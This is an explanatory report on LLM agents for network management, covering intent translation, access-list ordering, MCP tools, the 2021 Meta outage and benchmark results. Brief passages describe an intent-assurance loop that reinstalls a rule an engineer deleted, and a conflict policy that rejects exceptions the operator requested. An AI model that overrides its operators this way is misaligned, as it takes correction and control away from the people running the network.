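# How reliable are language models at managing networks? Errors, domain adaptation and the evidence operators need

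## What does a language model do when it manages a network?

Network management means configuring, monitoring and repairing the equipment that carries data between computers. Engineers have long done this by typing commands into individual devices or writing scripts to send them. Researchers and operators now also use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for parts of the job. *Intelligent Networks* (Filiposka, Pantazatos and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the association of European research networks GÉANT, describes models that turn an operator's request into device commands, explain alarms in plain language and help find the cause of a fault. According to the paper, the main hazard is that an LLM can produce a command that looks valid but is wrong. The harm a wrong command does depends on how the network's devices rely on one another.

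### Routers, routes and access lists

Data crosses a network in packets, small blocks that each carry the addresses of a sender and a destination. A router receives a packet on one of its interfaces (its connections to cables or to other networks), looks up the destination in a table of routes, and sends the packet out through another interface. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) defines a route as a set of destinations paired with the attributes of a path to them. The set is a prefix, a block of addresses that begin with the same digits. For example, 10.20.0.0/16 stands for every address that begins with 10.20.

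Engineers enter some routes by hand, and routers work out the rest by exchanging messages under a routing protocol. Inside one organisation, the protocol is often OSPF (Open Shortest Path First). *OSPF Version 2* (Moy, 1998) requires every router to send a description of its links to all the others, so they all hold the same map, and each computes the shortest paths from its own position. Between organisations, the protocol is BGP (Border Gateway Protocol). Each network uses it to advertise to its neighbours the prefixes it can reach and to withdraw those it no longer can, and chooses among its neighbours' routes by its own policy.

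As a result, the path from the branch office to the data centre depends on calculations by many routers, not on a setting in any single device. An engineer who raises the routing metric of one link on one router changes the map that all the routers use, and traffic may move onto a distant link that is too small for it. A mistake in what one network advertises over BGP can affect unrelated organisations.

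Routers also filter traffic, usually with access lists. *YANG Data Model for Network Access Control Lists (ACLs)* (Jethanandani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes an access list as an ordered set of rules, each of which pairs a test (say, a source address) with an action such as forwarding or dropping the packet. The device applies only the first rule that matches. A list has no effect until someone attaches it to an interface or a similar point, and lists for incoming and outgoing traffic are separate. Devices differ greatly in the tests and actions they support.

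Together, these settings make up a device's configuration, the text that determines how it behaves. Engineers read and change the configuration through a command-line interface (CLI), whose commands vary by vendor.

### Intent

Operators usually want access lists only for the result they produce, and the field calls a statement of that result intent. The usual reference is RFC 9315, *Intent-Based Networking* (Clemm, Ciavaglia and colleagues, 2022), which comes from a research group on network management and is not an Internet standard. It defines intent as the goals a network should meet and the outcomes it should deliver, stated "without specifying how to achieve or implement them". One of its examples is an instruction to steer traffic from one region away from a second region unless the traffic is bound for that second region. Under this definition, giving an interface an address is not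 intent, and neither is a rule that denies traffic to one prefix unless it comes from another, which the RFC classes as an access policy or firewall rule.

The distinction between an intent and a policy rule is less clear in practice than in the definition. "Keep guest Wi-Fi away from the payroll servers" states an outcome and leaves open where and how to filter, but the obvious way to achieve it is the kind of rule the definition excludes. Clemm and colleagues acknowledge that people use "intent" loosely, and they accept "rule intent" as a name for policy rules. For judging an LLM, the practical difference is how much the operator has left for the model to work out.

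### The model and the software around it

An LLM generates text, one fragment after another, from patterns it learned in training. On its own it has no connection to any network. According to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026), in office work generally this means that the model lists steps, a person carries them out, and the model guesses at whatever it cannot observe. Developers use several techniques, often together, to close this gap.

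A **tool call** is a structured request that the model writes to run an outside function, for example "show the routing table of router 7". Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, decides whether to allow the call, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. An **agent** is an LLM that works this way in a loop, reading each result and choosing the next action until it finishes or the harness stops it.

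The **Model Context Protocol (MCP)**, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common format for connecting models to tools and data. Under its specification, an application called a host connects through clients to servers, and each server can offer data, prompt templates, or functions for the model to execute. A company might run an MCP server in front of its routers with one function that reads a routing table and another that loads a new configuration. MCP has spread quickly, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of its development kits above 400 million a month. The protocol defines how requests are sent, but it doesn't help determine whether loading a particular configuration is a good idea.

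**Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)** means searching a store of documents and adding the relevant passages to the model's input. In networking, these might come from a vendor's manual, an address plan or last month's incident ticket. **Fine-tuning** means training an existing model further on examples from one field, such as configurations and annotated incident logs. An operator can correct a retrieved address plan in a minute but can't correct something the model learned in training that quickly, because fine-tuning changes the model itself, while retrieval changes only its input for a given request.

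### From a sentence to a live change

Suppose an operator types "keep guest Wi-Fi away from the payroll servers" into a system built on an LLM.

The first stage is interpretation, and the LLM does most of it. The sentence contains no addresses, so the model has to find out which block the guest network uses and which machines run payroll, either by searching an inventory or by asking. Guests should presumably keep their internet access, but it is less clear whether a backup payroll server at another site counts, or whether the servers may still send packets to guests. Clemm and colleagues expect this stage to take several exchanges, in which the system proposes a refined version of the request and the user confirms it.

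The next step is a formal requirement that a program can test: no packet from 10.20.0.0/16 may reach 10.50.8.0/24, and packets from 10.20.0.0/16 must still reach the internet. An LLM can draft this requirement, but someone who knows the network needs to confirm it, because every later check measures the change against it. If payroll moved to a different address block last year, the remaining stages will protect the wrong machines.

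The LLM then writes the commands. For a Cisco device that connects the guest network to everything else, they could look like this:

```
ip access-list extended GUEST-IN
 deny ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 10.50.8.0 0.0.0.255
 permit ip any any
interface Vlan20
 ip access-group GUEST-IN in
```

The "deny" line drops packets from guest addresses to payroll addresses, the "permit" line lets everything else through, and the last two lines apply the list to traffic arriving from the guest network. If the two rules are swapped, every packet matches "permit" first and nothing is blocked. If the "permit" line is missing, guests also lose the internet, because Cisco devices drop any packet that no rule matches. If the last two lines are missing, the list has no effect. All three faulty versions are still well-formed text. Even the correct version covers only this device and only the older IPv4 addresses,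 so a guest laptop that uses IPv6 could still reach payroll.

Ordinary software and people check the model's work. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026), a working draft for the research group that produced RFC 9315, proposes a sequence of controls. A program first compares the generated configuration with a schema, a formal description of what a valid configuration may contain. A second program checks whether the agent has permission for the operation. If either check fails, the system returns structured feedback and the LLM tries again. A schema check would pass all the faulty access lists above, so operators may add a verifier, a program that computes from the configurations whether guest packets can reach payroll. A human operator then approves, modifies, rejects or defers the change. Cui and colleagues want a person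 at this point partly because some relevant facts, such as planned maintenance or a promise to one customer, may not appear in any document or measurement the model can reach.

Ordinary software again handles deployment. In their design, it is the management system the operator already has. The order of steps matters even when the final configuration is right. If the system attaches the list first and then enters the rules one at a time, guests lose all access from the time it enters the "deny" line until it enters the "permit" line. Careful operators therefore change a few devices first and keep the old configuration ready to restore.

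Observation is the last step, and it continues after deployment. Monitoring software can send test packets from the guest network or read the counters that some devices keep for each access-list rule. An LLM may summarise the results or start looking for a cause when a test fails. Clemm and colleagues stress that intent stays in force after deployment and that a network can drift away from it. For example, six months later another engineer might add a second block of guest addresses that the access list does not cover, and guests could reach payroll again even though nobody had touched the original change.

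### Four degrees of authority

The same model can have very different levels of authority in this process. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of LLMs in network and IT operations, classifies systems by whether they may use tools that read, propose or execute. If we add plain question answering as the lowest level, there are four levels of authority.

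| Degree | In the guest Wi-Fi case | What a mistake leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The model explains, from its training or from documents, how to isolate a guest network | The operator gets bad advice |
| Reading live devices | The model displays access lists and routes and reports whether guests can reach payroll | The operator acts on a false picture of the network |
| Proposing changes | The model writes the access list and submits it for approval | A faulty change goes live if the checks and the reviewer both miss it |
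| Making changes | The model loads the access list onto the device | The network may fail before anyone has looked |

Bilal and colleagues classify systems slightly differently. Their scale runs from a read-only copilot, through an analyst that queries live systems and a planner that proposes changes and may carry out a limited set of them, to a closed-loop controller that detects, repairs and checks by itself. (Telecoms companies have a separate scale for the autonomy of whole networks.) Their search, which ran to August 2026, found 13 operational systems with a published evaluation. One was a copilot and seven were analysts, so most of the systems only read information, where mistakes are easiest to recover from. The other five were planners. Four of them executed changes, in an operational case or in a test environment, but none of the evaluations covered the whole process from proposal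 through independent checking and execution to rollback, the return to the earlier configuration. No system demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance.

The degrees are effective only if software enforces them, because a model instructed to change nothing can still make changes. Cui and colleagues propose registering each agent as a separate user on the network's devices, with its own list of permitted operations, so that a device refuses a forbidden command whatever the model writes. That works as long as the permitted commands do only what their users believe they do. In 2021, a permitted command on one of the world's largest networks did something its users did not expect.

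### The Meta outage of October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. No LLM was involved, but the outage shows how much one command can disrupt, even at a company with expert staff and automatic checks.

Facebook (2021) reported the next day that the trouble began in its backbone, the tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable that link its data centres. During routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. Richard (2022), a Meta reliability engineer, attributes the failure to configuration changes that resulted from the maintenance commands in the talk *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*.

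Facebook had an audit tool that should have stopped dangerous commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through. The company's published account does not identify the command, the tool or the bug, and a spokesperson had nothing to add when Communications of the ACM asked about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a second, independently written check would have caught the error.

A local rule then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran servers for DNS, the system that translates names such as facebook.com into addresses, and advertised the location of those servers to the rest of the internet over BGP. Each site withdrew its advertisement whenever it lost contact with the data centres. That is sensible when one site has a fault, since users then go to another. With the backbone gone, all the sites lost contact at once and withdrew their advertisements. The DNS servers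 were still running, but the rest of the internet had no route to them.

The failure also made repair harder. Engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, their separate emergency connection was down too, and many of their diagnostic tools needed DNS. The company had to send people to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. An LLM agent that manages routers over the same network it is changing would face a similar problem, because a rollback command cannot arrive over a link that the change has cut. Once the backbone was up, a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and an abrupt rise could have damaged electrical systems. Engineers restored the load gradually, relying on drills that had simulated the loss of a whole region, though never of the entire backbone.

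## Why do models misread what an operator wants?

A maintenance command at Facebook that was meant to measure backbone capacity disconnected the backbone instead. When an operator asks a language model in ordinary words to make a change, an error can occur even before a command exists, because the model must first work out what the operator means. This involves five tasks, and the model can fail at any of them.

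| Task | Request | Possible misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting names and values | "Allow ten devices on port 8" | The configuration allows one device |
| Filling in what is missing | "Send me regular reports on the Paris network" | The model picks a daily report, but the operator needed one every five minutes |
| Resolving ambiguity | "Block the backup server" | The model blocks the machine that stores backups, not the standby payroll server |
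| Detecting conflict with existing policy | "Let the auditors reach payroll" | The model adds a rule, but an older one still drops the auditors' packets |
| Recognising a request that cannot be met | "Keep the delay from Paris to Sydney under 10 milliseconds" | The model reserves capacity, although light in a fibre needs over 80 milliseconds for the distance |

Better models should make fewer errors such as writing "one" instead of "ten". But even a perfect model can't tell which machine an operator calls "the backup server" unless its input includes that information.

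### Correct format, wrong meaning

Programs that receive a model's output usually require a fixed format, such as JSON. A format check catches missing brackets and unknown commands but not a wrong number. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (Alsamarneh and Alhussein, 2026) gives two valid commands for a Juniper switch that are identical except that one ends in "mac-limit 10" and the other in "mac-limit 1". The first allows up to ten hardware addresses on a port and the second allows one. The pair scores 0.933 out of 1 on a common measure of text similarity, so a benchmark that used this measure would count the wrong command as nearly perfect.

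In *Towards End-to-End Network Intent Management with Large Language Models*, Dinh, Cherrared and colleagues (2025) at the telecoms company Orange gave six models ten orders for 5G services, ten times each. The models had to produce settings for the radio network, which connects phones to base stations, and for the core network, which authenticates users and routes their traffic. The format score was the share of outputs that the deployment software could read, and the accuracy score was the share of values that matched an expert's reference. Without an example of the expected output, every model scored zero for accuracy. With several worked examples, GPT-4 scored 0.89 for format and 0.62 for accuracy, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.94 and 0.93. Because accuracy is averaged over individual values, even an output with a high score can contain a wrong value, and a single wrong value can set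 up the wrong service.

Models did better on an older benchmark, *NetConfEval* (2024), largely because its requests left nothing to interpret. Wang, Scazzariello and colleagues generated 3,200 requirements for a network of 33 routers and used fixed templates to turn them into English sentences, such as one requiring traffic from one switch to a computer to pass through another switch. The models had to translate the sentences back into a formal specification. GPT-4-Turbo translated batches of 20 with 100% accuracy, at about a tenth of the cost of translating them one by one. Accuracy fell as the batches grew, more steeply for weaker models. At around 100 requirements per batch, the output usually broke off, and Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were reaching their length limits. Much of the fall may therefore not apply to newer models, which can write far longer answers.

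The same benchmark also tested whether models could turn requirements into calls to the right functions. Here GPT-4-Turbo occasionally failed on the smallest batches, because it merged two requirements into a single call. (Values can also change after a model has read them correctly, as when an agent rewrites an address partway through a long task.)

### Matching a request to a known type

Accepting only a few types of request can leave less room for error. *Semantic Routing for Enhanced Performance of LLM-Assisted Intent-Based 5G Core Network Management* (Manias, Chouman and Shami, 2024) uses six types from a specification by 3GPP, the body that writes mobile-network standards. They cover deploying a network, modifying it, assuring its performance, reporting on an earlier intent, checking whether a change is feasible, and sending regular notifications.

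Their method, semantic routing, compares each request with example sentences that engineers write for each type of request. An encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, gives similar numbers to sentences with similar meanings. The router measures how close the request's numbers are to those of the examples. If the similarity exceeds the threshold for a type, the software starts the actions prepared for that type. If no type qualifies, the router returns "None" and starts nothing.

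Manias and colleagues had previously listed the categories in an LLM's instructions. That worked at first, but after a while the model began to rename them, and "Performance Assurance Intent" became "Performance Intent" or "Intent Assurance". A router can't invent a category, and this one was also about 50 times as fast, but it can still choose the wrong category. On 180 test requests, it reached only about 60% accuracy with a free encoder and five handwritten examples per type. Adding reworded versions of those examples raised accuracy by about ten points, and a commercial encoder from OpenAI did considerably better.

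By August 2026 the approach had improved on a narrower task. In *Advanced LLM-Enhanced Intent-Based 5G Network Management using Dynamic Semantic Routes*, Townsend and Manias (2026) kept two of the six types, notifications and reports, and wrote forty examples for each. With OpenAI's encoder, they classified requests with above 99% accuracy. They then had Mistral 7B, a small open model, extract the details from forty requests of each type. They excluded one notification request that had been classified as the wrong type, and the model handled 38 of the other 39 notification requests correctly. The one failure was a formatting error, in which the model wrote "60 minutes" where the software expected "1 hour".

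The model also got 38 of the 40 report requests right, but here the two failures changed the meaning. It listed only the last three intents when asked for the last four, and the second and third most recent when asked for the last two. Townsend and Manias plan to add a check that finds and corrects non-sequential lists, but both of these lists are sequential, so a check for gaps would miss both errors. The software would need to compare each list with the number in the request.

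The "None" result matters for safety because a stray message that matches a type could cause an unwanted change to the 5G core. A higher threshold prevents more of these false matches but also misses more genuine requests. Townsend and Manias saw both effects when they tuned the thresholds for an encoder from Mistral.

### What the request leaves out

Orange's system is designed for customers who specify almost nothing. One example request is "I need to establish URLLC slices for the Paris region". A slice is a virtual network that shares equipment with others, and a URLLC slice is for traffic that tolerates very little delay or loss. The request contains no numbers, so the system looks up the matching product in a catalogue and finds a maximum delay of 10 milliseconds, 99.999% reliability and 1,000 users. This is safer than letting the model guess, but a customer with 3,000 machines would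 still get a service for 1,000 unless someone asked how many it had.

Requirements that the operator takes for granted are harder for a model to supply. *Intent-Based Network for RAN Management with Large Language Models* (Bimo, Canaveras Galdon and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to control a simulated radio network with two base stations and 18 phones. Its example intent asks for energy efficiency above 800,000 bits per joule in one cell, the area that a base station's signal covers. In one run the model cut transmit power from about 30 to 11 dBm, roughly an eightieth of the original, and efficiency rose from about 770,000 to 800,000 bits per joule. An operator who asks for efficiency presumably also wants phones at the edge of the cell to keep their signal, but the example intent sets no minimum for coverage. The simulated phones also stood still, so none could move out of range of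 the weaker signal.

Alsamarneh and Alhussein tested which missing information matters most. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 941 requests and commands for one model of Juniper switch, then tested it on 198 requests, most of them deliberately vague. Some requests left out a value, such as by mentioning "the port serving our core switch uplink" without a port number. Others described the task unclearly, as when an engineer used to Cisco equipment asks for "sticky" addresses, a feature that Juniper calls "persistent-learning". When a value was missing, the model could earn full marks by writing a placeholder.

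| Help given to the model | Commands that matched the reference exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Missing values | 21% |
| First two keywords of the command | 23% |
| General form of the command | 67% |

Supplying the missing values barely helped, so Llama-3.1-8B's main difficulty was finding the right command. Even when given the general form of the command, it got a third wrong. The data contained only one correct answer per request, so an equivalent command would count as an error. Llama-3.1-8B is also far weaker than the best models of 2026, which would probably find the right command more often.

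### One request, two configurations

Suppose the guest network from the earlier example now has this access list:

```
ip access-list extended GUEST-IN
 10 deny ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 10.50.8.0 0.0.0.255
 20 deny ip 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 10.0.0.0 0.255.255.255
 30 permit ip any any
```

Lines 10 and 30 are the two earlier rules, and the new line 20 keeps guests out of the rest of the company's network. The operator types "let guests open the web servers in the data centre". The data centre uses every address that begins with 10.50, and secure web traffic uses port 443, so the model writes a correct rule:

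```
permit tcp 10.20.0.0 0.0.255.255 10.50.0.0 0.0.255.255 eq 443
```

Only the first matching line applies, so the new rule's effect depends on its position. At line 5, it lets guests reach every web server in the data centre, including any in payroll. At line 15, it lets them reach the other web servers, but line 10 still protects payroll. At line 25, it would have no effect because line 20 would already have dropped the traffic. Lines 5 and 15 are both valid positions that fit the operator's wording.

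The question "Should guests be able to open the payroll web server at 10.50.8.20?" is useful because the rule belongs at line 5 if the answer is yes and at line 15 if it is no. A more general question, such as "Do you want to give guests access to web servers in the data centre?", would get a yes in both cases.

A program can find such questions. *LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype called Clarify, in which an LLM writes the new rule in isolation, along with a formal statement of what it should do. The operator checks the statement, and Batfish, a program that analyses configurations, checks the rule against it. Batfish then compares the configurations that result from placing the rule at different positions in the list and looks for a case that they treat differently. The operator sees both outcomes for that case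 and picks one. In the paper's worked example, a new rule for BGP routes makes the router accept a certain route when placed at the top of the list, but at the bottom, an older rule rejects the route first.

Under the full method, each answer rules out half of the remaining positions, so a list with 100 overlapping rules would need at most seven questions. The prototype can place a new rule only at the top or bottom of the list. In a small test on three routers, GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt, so better translation would not have removed any of the 17 questions about placement that the operator still had to answer.

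Mondal and colleagues also counted how often real access lists contain overlapping rules with opposite actions. At a large cloud provider, 69 of 237 access lists had such overlaps, and 48 of those had more than 20. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 access lists had them, or about 18.6% excluding the simpler cases in which one rule covers all the traffic of another. Only 2 of the campus's 169 route policies had any overlap. Ambiguity about where to place a rule is therefore common in access lists but can be rare in route policies.

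Clarify's questions settle where a rule goes, but not which port or feature the operator meant. Alsamarneh and Alhussein propose using the model's uncertainty to detect when those details are unclear. They ran each request up to 30 times and measured how much the answers varied. Requests with more varied answers tended to have more errors, but the link was moderate (a rank correlation between -0.25 and -0.59, depending on the help given). They then measured uncertainty word by word. The model tended to be uncertain about values, such as port numbers, when the request left them out, and about command keywords when the request described the task unclearly. A system could use this difference to ask "which port?" when a value is missing, and ask the operator to rephrase only when the task is unclear.

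A model that makes the same mistake every time appears certain. When the model did not have the general form of the command, its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 56 to 59 percentage points over 30 runs. Alsamarneh and Alhussein therefore recommend using the confidence signal to decide which commands a person should review first, but not yet to approve commands automatically.

### Conflicts and impossible requests

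Even a clear request can contradict an existing one. In NetConfEval, Wang and colleagues planted contradictions among the requirements. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo found almost all the direct ones, such as one rule that lets a computer reach another and a second rule that forbids it. They usually missed indirect ones, such as one requirement that sends traffic to a computer through a certain switch and another that bars the switch from reaching that computer. The models also reported conflicts that did not exist. Small batches keep translation accurate but make contradictions harder to find, because the model never processes requirements from different batches together. Wang and colleagues suggest giving the combined result to a solver, a program that determines whether all the requirements can be satisfied together.

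Hossain and Aljoby (2025), in *NetIntent*, work with networks in which a central controller installs rules on switches, and list six types of conflict between two rules:

- **Redundancy:** a narrow rule repeats what a broader one already does.
- **Overlap:** two rules with the same action share some traffic.
- **Shadowing:** a broad rule with higher priority stops another rule from taking effect.
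- **Generalisation:** a narrow rule with higher priority makes an exception to a broader one.
- **Correlation:** two rules share some traffic but treat it differently.
- **Imbrication:** one rule matches hardware addresses and the other IP addresses, so it is unclear which packets match both.

Engineers often write exceptions on purpose, so software that detects a conflict between rules still has to find out whether it was intended. NetIntent uses an LLM to detect conflicts and a fixed policy to resolve them. Under this policy, rules that block traffic take precedence over rules that forward it. Between rules of the same type, the more specific one takes precedence, and if they are equally specific, the one with higher priority does.

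For the guest request, this policy would keep payroll safe, but it would also give line 20 priority over the new rule, so guests would not get access to any web server. The system logs the losing rule, but notifying the user is optional. This cautious policy would reject every exception to a block, even those the operator explicitly requested. Hossain and Aljoby also report that a well-prompted LLM can detect almost every conflict, but their two tests contained only 4 and 10 conflicting pairs, far too few to establish a low failure rate.

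Some requests can't be met. In the radio experiment, Bimo and colleagues gradually raised the efficiency target. The system met a target of 800,000 bits per joule in two or three rounds of adjustment and 803,000 in four. At 805,000 it stopped after seven rounds without success, because transmit power had reached the limit of its allowed range. Stopping was correct, but the system detected that the target was out of reach only by repeatedly changing the network's settings, which could have disrupted calls on a live network. One of 3GPP's six types of intent is a feasibility check, meant to let an operator find out beforehand whether a request can be met. A request may also rest on a false premise, as when a trouble ticket attributes a fault to a healthy device.

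### When a correct intent stops being met

In the guest Wi-Fi example, the network drifted away from a correctly deployed intent when an engineer added new addresses. This intent drift can also happen when nobody changes a setting. Suppose an operator asks for a delay below 10 milliseconds and the network delivers 6. As more users join over the following months, the delay rises to 9 milliseconds and then to 11. Intent assurance means continually comparing the network with the intent and correcting any departure.

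The simplest form, static assurance, checks that the right rule is still on the right device and perhaps that its packet counter is rising. It would miss the problem in the delay example, because the rule is present and in use. Dynamic assurance measures the result, such as delay, lost packets or data rate.

NetIntent combines the two. Its software first reads the rule from the device and reinstalls it if it is missing or different. It then sends test traffic and compares the counters before and after to determine whether the intent is met. For example, the count for a forwarding rule should rise by at least the number of test packets. If the results are wrong, an LLM receives the rule and the measurements and ranks likely causes and repairs. The software carries out a repair and tests again, and after a set number of attempts it alerts the operator.

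This loop enforces the system's interpretation of the request, even if the model misread it at the start. The stored rule would then be wrong, and if an engineer deleted it directly from the switch, the software would put it back.

Drift usually begins with small, persistent changes in measurements, but many systems react only after a violation. *AI-driven Intent-Based Networking Approach for Self-configuration of Next Generation Networks* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) proposes predicting violations and finding the intent that causes them. When one application takes too much processor time on a shared machine, others slow down and several intents drift at once, but repairing the slowed applications would not help. The proposal is at an early stage, with promising results in controlled scenarios, but labelled records of such incidents are scarce. In *Generative AI for Next-Generation Intent-Based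 Networking in 6G* (Mekrache, 2026), machine-learning models detect anomalies, and an LLM helps to explain the cause and the correction in plain language.

All of these methods depend on accurate measurements. Bimo and colleagues found that the figures their simulator aggregated over time often did not reflect the network's true state. A model that relies on such figures may try to fix a problem that does not exist, and its change then affects the next measurements.

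## Why do agents go wrong when they use network tools over many steps?

An agent works in a loop, so a mistake in one round can mislead it in the next. It can go wrong when it chooses a tool, writes the call, has the harness run it, reads the output, updates its plan or decides whether to stop. These mistakes can occur even in runs that end well.

### A run that succeeded on turn 19 of 20

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *NetConfArena*, published the full record of a run in which an agent configured four emulated routers named Core, Aria, Brick and Eason. The links form a ring from Core to Aria, Eason, Brick and back to Core. The routers use RIP (Routing Information Protocol), an old protocol that prefers the route with the fewest hops and treats 16 hops as unreachable. The agent had three goals, each for a different block of addresses on Core:

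- All traffic to the first block should enter Core over the link from Brick.
- Traffic from Brick to the second block should go the long way round, through Eason and Aria.
- Aria and Brick should be able to reach the third block, but Eason should not.

The agent added extra hops to selected route announcements so that routers would avoid those routes. On turn 3 it wrote such a rule for the first block. The command belongs in the RIP settings, but the agent had just defined an access list and was still in the mode for editing those lists, so Core rejected it. The agent entered the command again in the right place, and Core accepted it.

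On turn 5 the agent added a rule for the third block on the same interface. Core accepted this rule too, but the new rule replaced the first one without warning. It also cut off Aria instead of Eason, which still learned the route through Brick.

The agent waited 30 seconds for the routers to exchange announcements, checked their routes and found that only one goal was met. When it reread Core's configuration, it saw that the first rule had disappeared. It restored that rule and moved the block on the third set of addresses to Eason, where the router rejected another command. After waiting again and running a final round of checks, it submitted on turn 19 of the 20 allowed.

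Much of this trouble arose because a command's effect depends on the device's current state. *NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, 2026) gives the example of a command that enables OSPF on an interface. The command is syntactically valid, but it fails if the OSPF process does not exist yet, the interface has no address or an older statement conflicts with it.

The order of commands matters for the same reason. With OSPF, an engineer must assign addresses and then group interfaces into areas before routers can form the neighbour relationships they use to share their maps of the network. A wrong address makes every later check fail, and the agent may look for a separate cause each time.

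Routers also need time to settle after a change, a process engineers call convergence. Twabi and colleagues model this as a pending state between the command and its result. An agent that checks during this time may find the old route, the new one or none. It can then conclude that a correct command failed and undo it, but if it waits after every command, it may run out of time.

### How each step fails

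Choosing the right tool is fairly easy for agents when the procedure is short. *Beyond State Machines* (Garigipati, Ayan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could give a phone its internet address. They had to authorise the phone, look up the address reserved for it and record the assignment, in that order, without using two tools that hand out new addresses. Three of the four models, all from the Qwen family, succeeded in most runs. The smallest, with 0.8 billion parameters, often called tools that the procedure did not include, repeated calls or stopped early.

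Garigipati and colleagues then gave the three larger models 100 tools and tested them on procedures of up to 50 steps. All three became less reliable as the procedures grew longer. In the short test, agents made the fewest errors when a single tool contained the whole procedure and ordinary software made the individual calls. That works only for procedures someone has written in advance, and much of the appeal of agents is that they can handle tasks that have no written procedure.

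After choosing a tool, an agent must write a call that the harness and the device will accept. In NetConfArena, the routers or the emulator rejected 45.5% of the configuration and diagnostic actions from qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, but 2.0% from the much larger deepseek-v4-pro. Both figures are for runs without "thinking", a mode in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. A call can also fail before it reaches a device. The harness accepted one action per turn, and the share of qwen3-32B's turns with no usable action rose from 0.5% to 13.0% with thinking on.

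Even a correct tool call can change before it reaches the program that runs it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, examined 47,828 shell commands that coding agents had run on Windows computers at one company. The Bash tool of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, altered 12.0% of the commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. For example, one layer of software might remove quotation marks that the next layer needed. Where backslashes changed, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases.

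These were general computer commands, and nobody has published a similar count for routers, but the same kind of fault could affect network configuration. The Windows command prompt, for example, ends a command at its first line break, so a harness that passed a multi-line access list through it would deliver only the first line. The agent's log would still contain the full list. When Yang and colleagues tested methods that diagnose failures from such logs, the methods attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the software in between had caused more than half. Their repair either delivers the command in a form that the faulty layer can't alter or blocks it, and it recovered 79.2% of the failures that involved an altered command.

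Tool output can also mislead the agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers. Of these, 949 included instructions for what to do next, and half of those instructions depended on information about the caller that the server couldn't have. When a login had expired, the instruction was usually to run a terminal command, change a configuration or visit a web page. An agent that can act only through the server's tools can't do any of these, but the five OpenAI models in the experiment tried anyway. When the message named the login tool instead, agents recovered from 84% of expired logins.

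Agents also need to treat success messages with care. In *A Framework to Evaluate LLM Agents for Network Configuration*, a working draft from an overlapping team, Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that returns "success" or an error for each command. They point out that a command with correct syntax may not take effect where the agent intended. In the 19-turn run, the router accepted the most harmful command.

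To update its plan, the agent has to recognise its own mistakes, and models do this poorly without outside evidence. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites a comparison of three models in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors unaided, while the most accurate model corrected only 16.7%. One explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes but the remaining ones are harder to find. The survey reports better results when something outside the model checks the work. A network agent can check its work by reading a routing table or sending a test packet. The DeepSeek models in NetConfArena spent more than half of their actions on such checks.

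During a long run, the history may exceed the model's input limit, and harnesses then often replace older parts with a summary. According to *The Horizon Gap*, a summary can drop a safety rule that the agent has not yet needed, such as an instruction to leave one router alone.

### NetConfArena

The last step, deciding when to stop, is best studied across many complete runs. NetConfArena, from August 2026, has 3,840. Its 96 task templates come from vendor manuals, public tutorials and lab exercises. BGP is the subject of 41 templates and MPLS, in which routers forward packets by short labels instead of looking up their addresses, of 31. The rest cover OSPF, RIP, static routes and tunnels. An LLM converted the source material into tasks, people reviewed them, and scripts applied a reference solution in the emulator to confirm that each task was solvable.

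Liu and colleagues made five versions of each template with different names, addresses and other parameters, which gave 480 tasks. They ran each task once with each of four models, with thinking on and off. The agents worked on small networks of emulated routers that ran vendors' own software, whereas NetArena, the closest earlier benchmark, uses a single router. The agents could read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostic commands, wait or submit.

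Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, for example whether the best route to a block of addresses went through the right neighbour. Grading behaviour is better than grading text because different commands can do the same job. In one task from the draft by Cui, Liu and colleagues, a route can correctly name either the next router's address or the outgoing interface.

| Model | Thinking | Average share of tests passed | Tasks with every test passed | Runs that hit the turn limit | Submitted with no attempt at configuration | Other wrong submissions |
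|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | Off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 83.3% | 0% | 12.1% |
| qwen3-8B | On | 45.7% | 9.4% | 44.6% | 0% | 46.0% |
| qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 0% | 37.3% |
| qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 40.0% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | Off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 35.0% | 0% | 14.8% |
| deepseek-v4-flash | On | 93.3% | 79.4% | 24.6% | 0% | 7.9% |
| deepseek-v4-pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 23.5% | 0% | 3.3% |
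| deepseek-v4-pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% | 9.8% |

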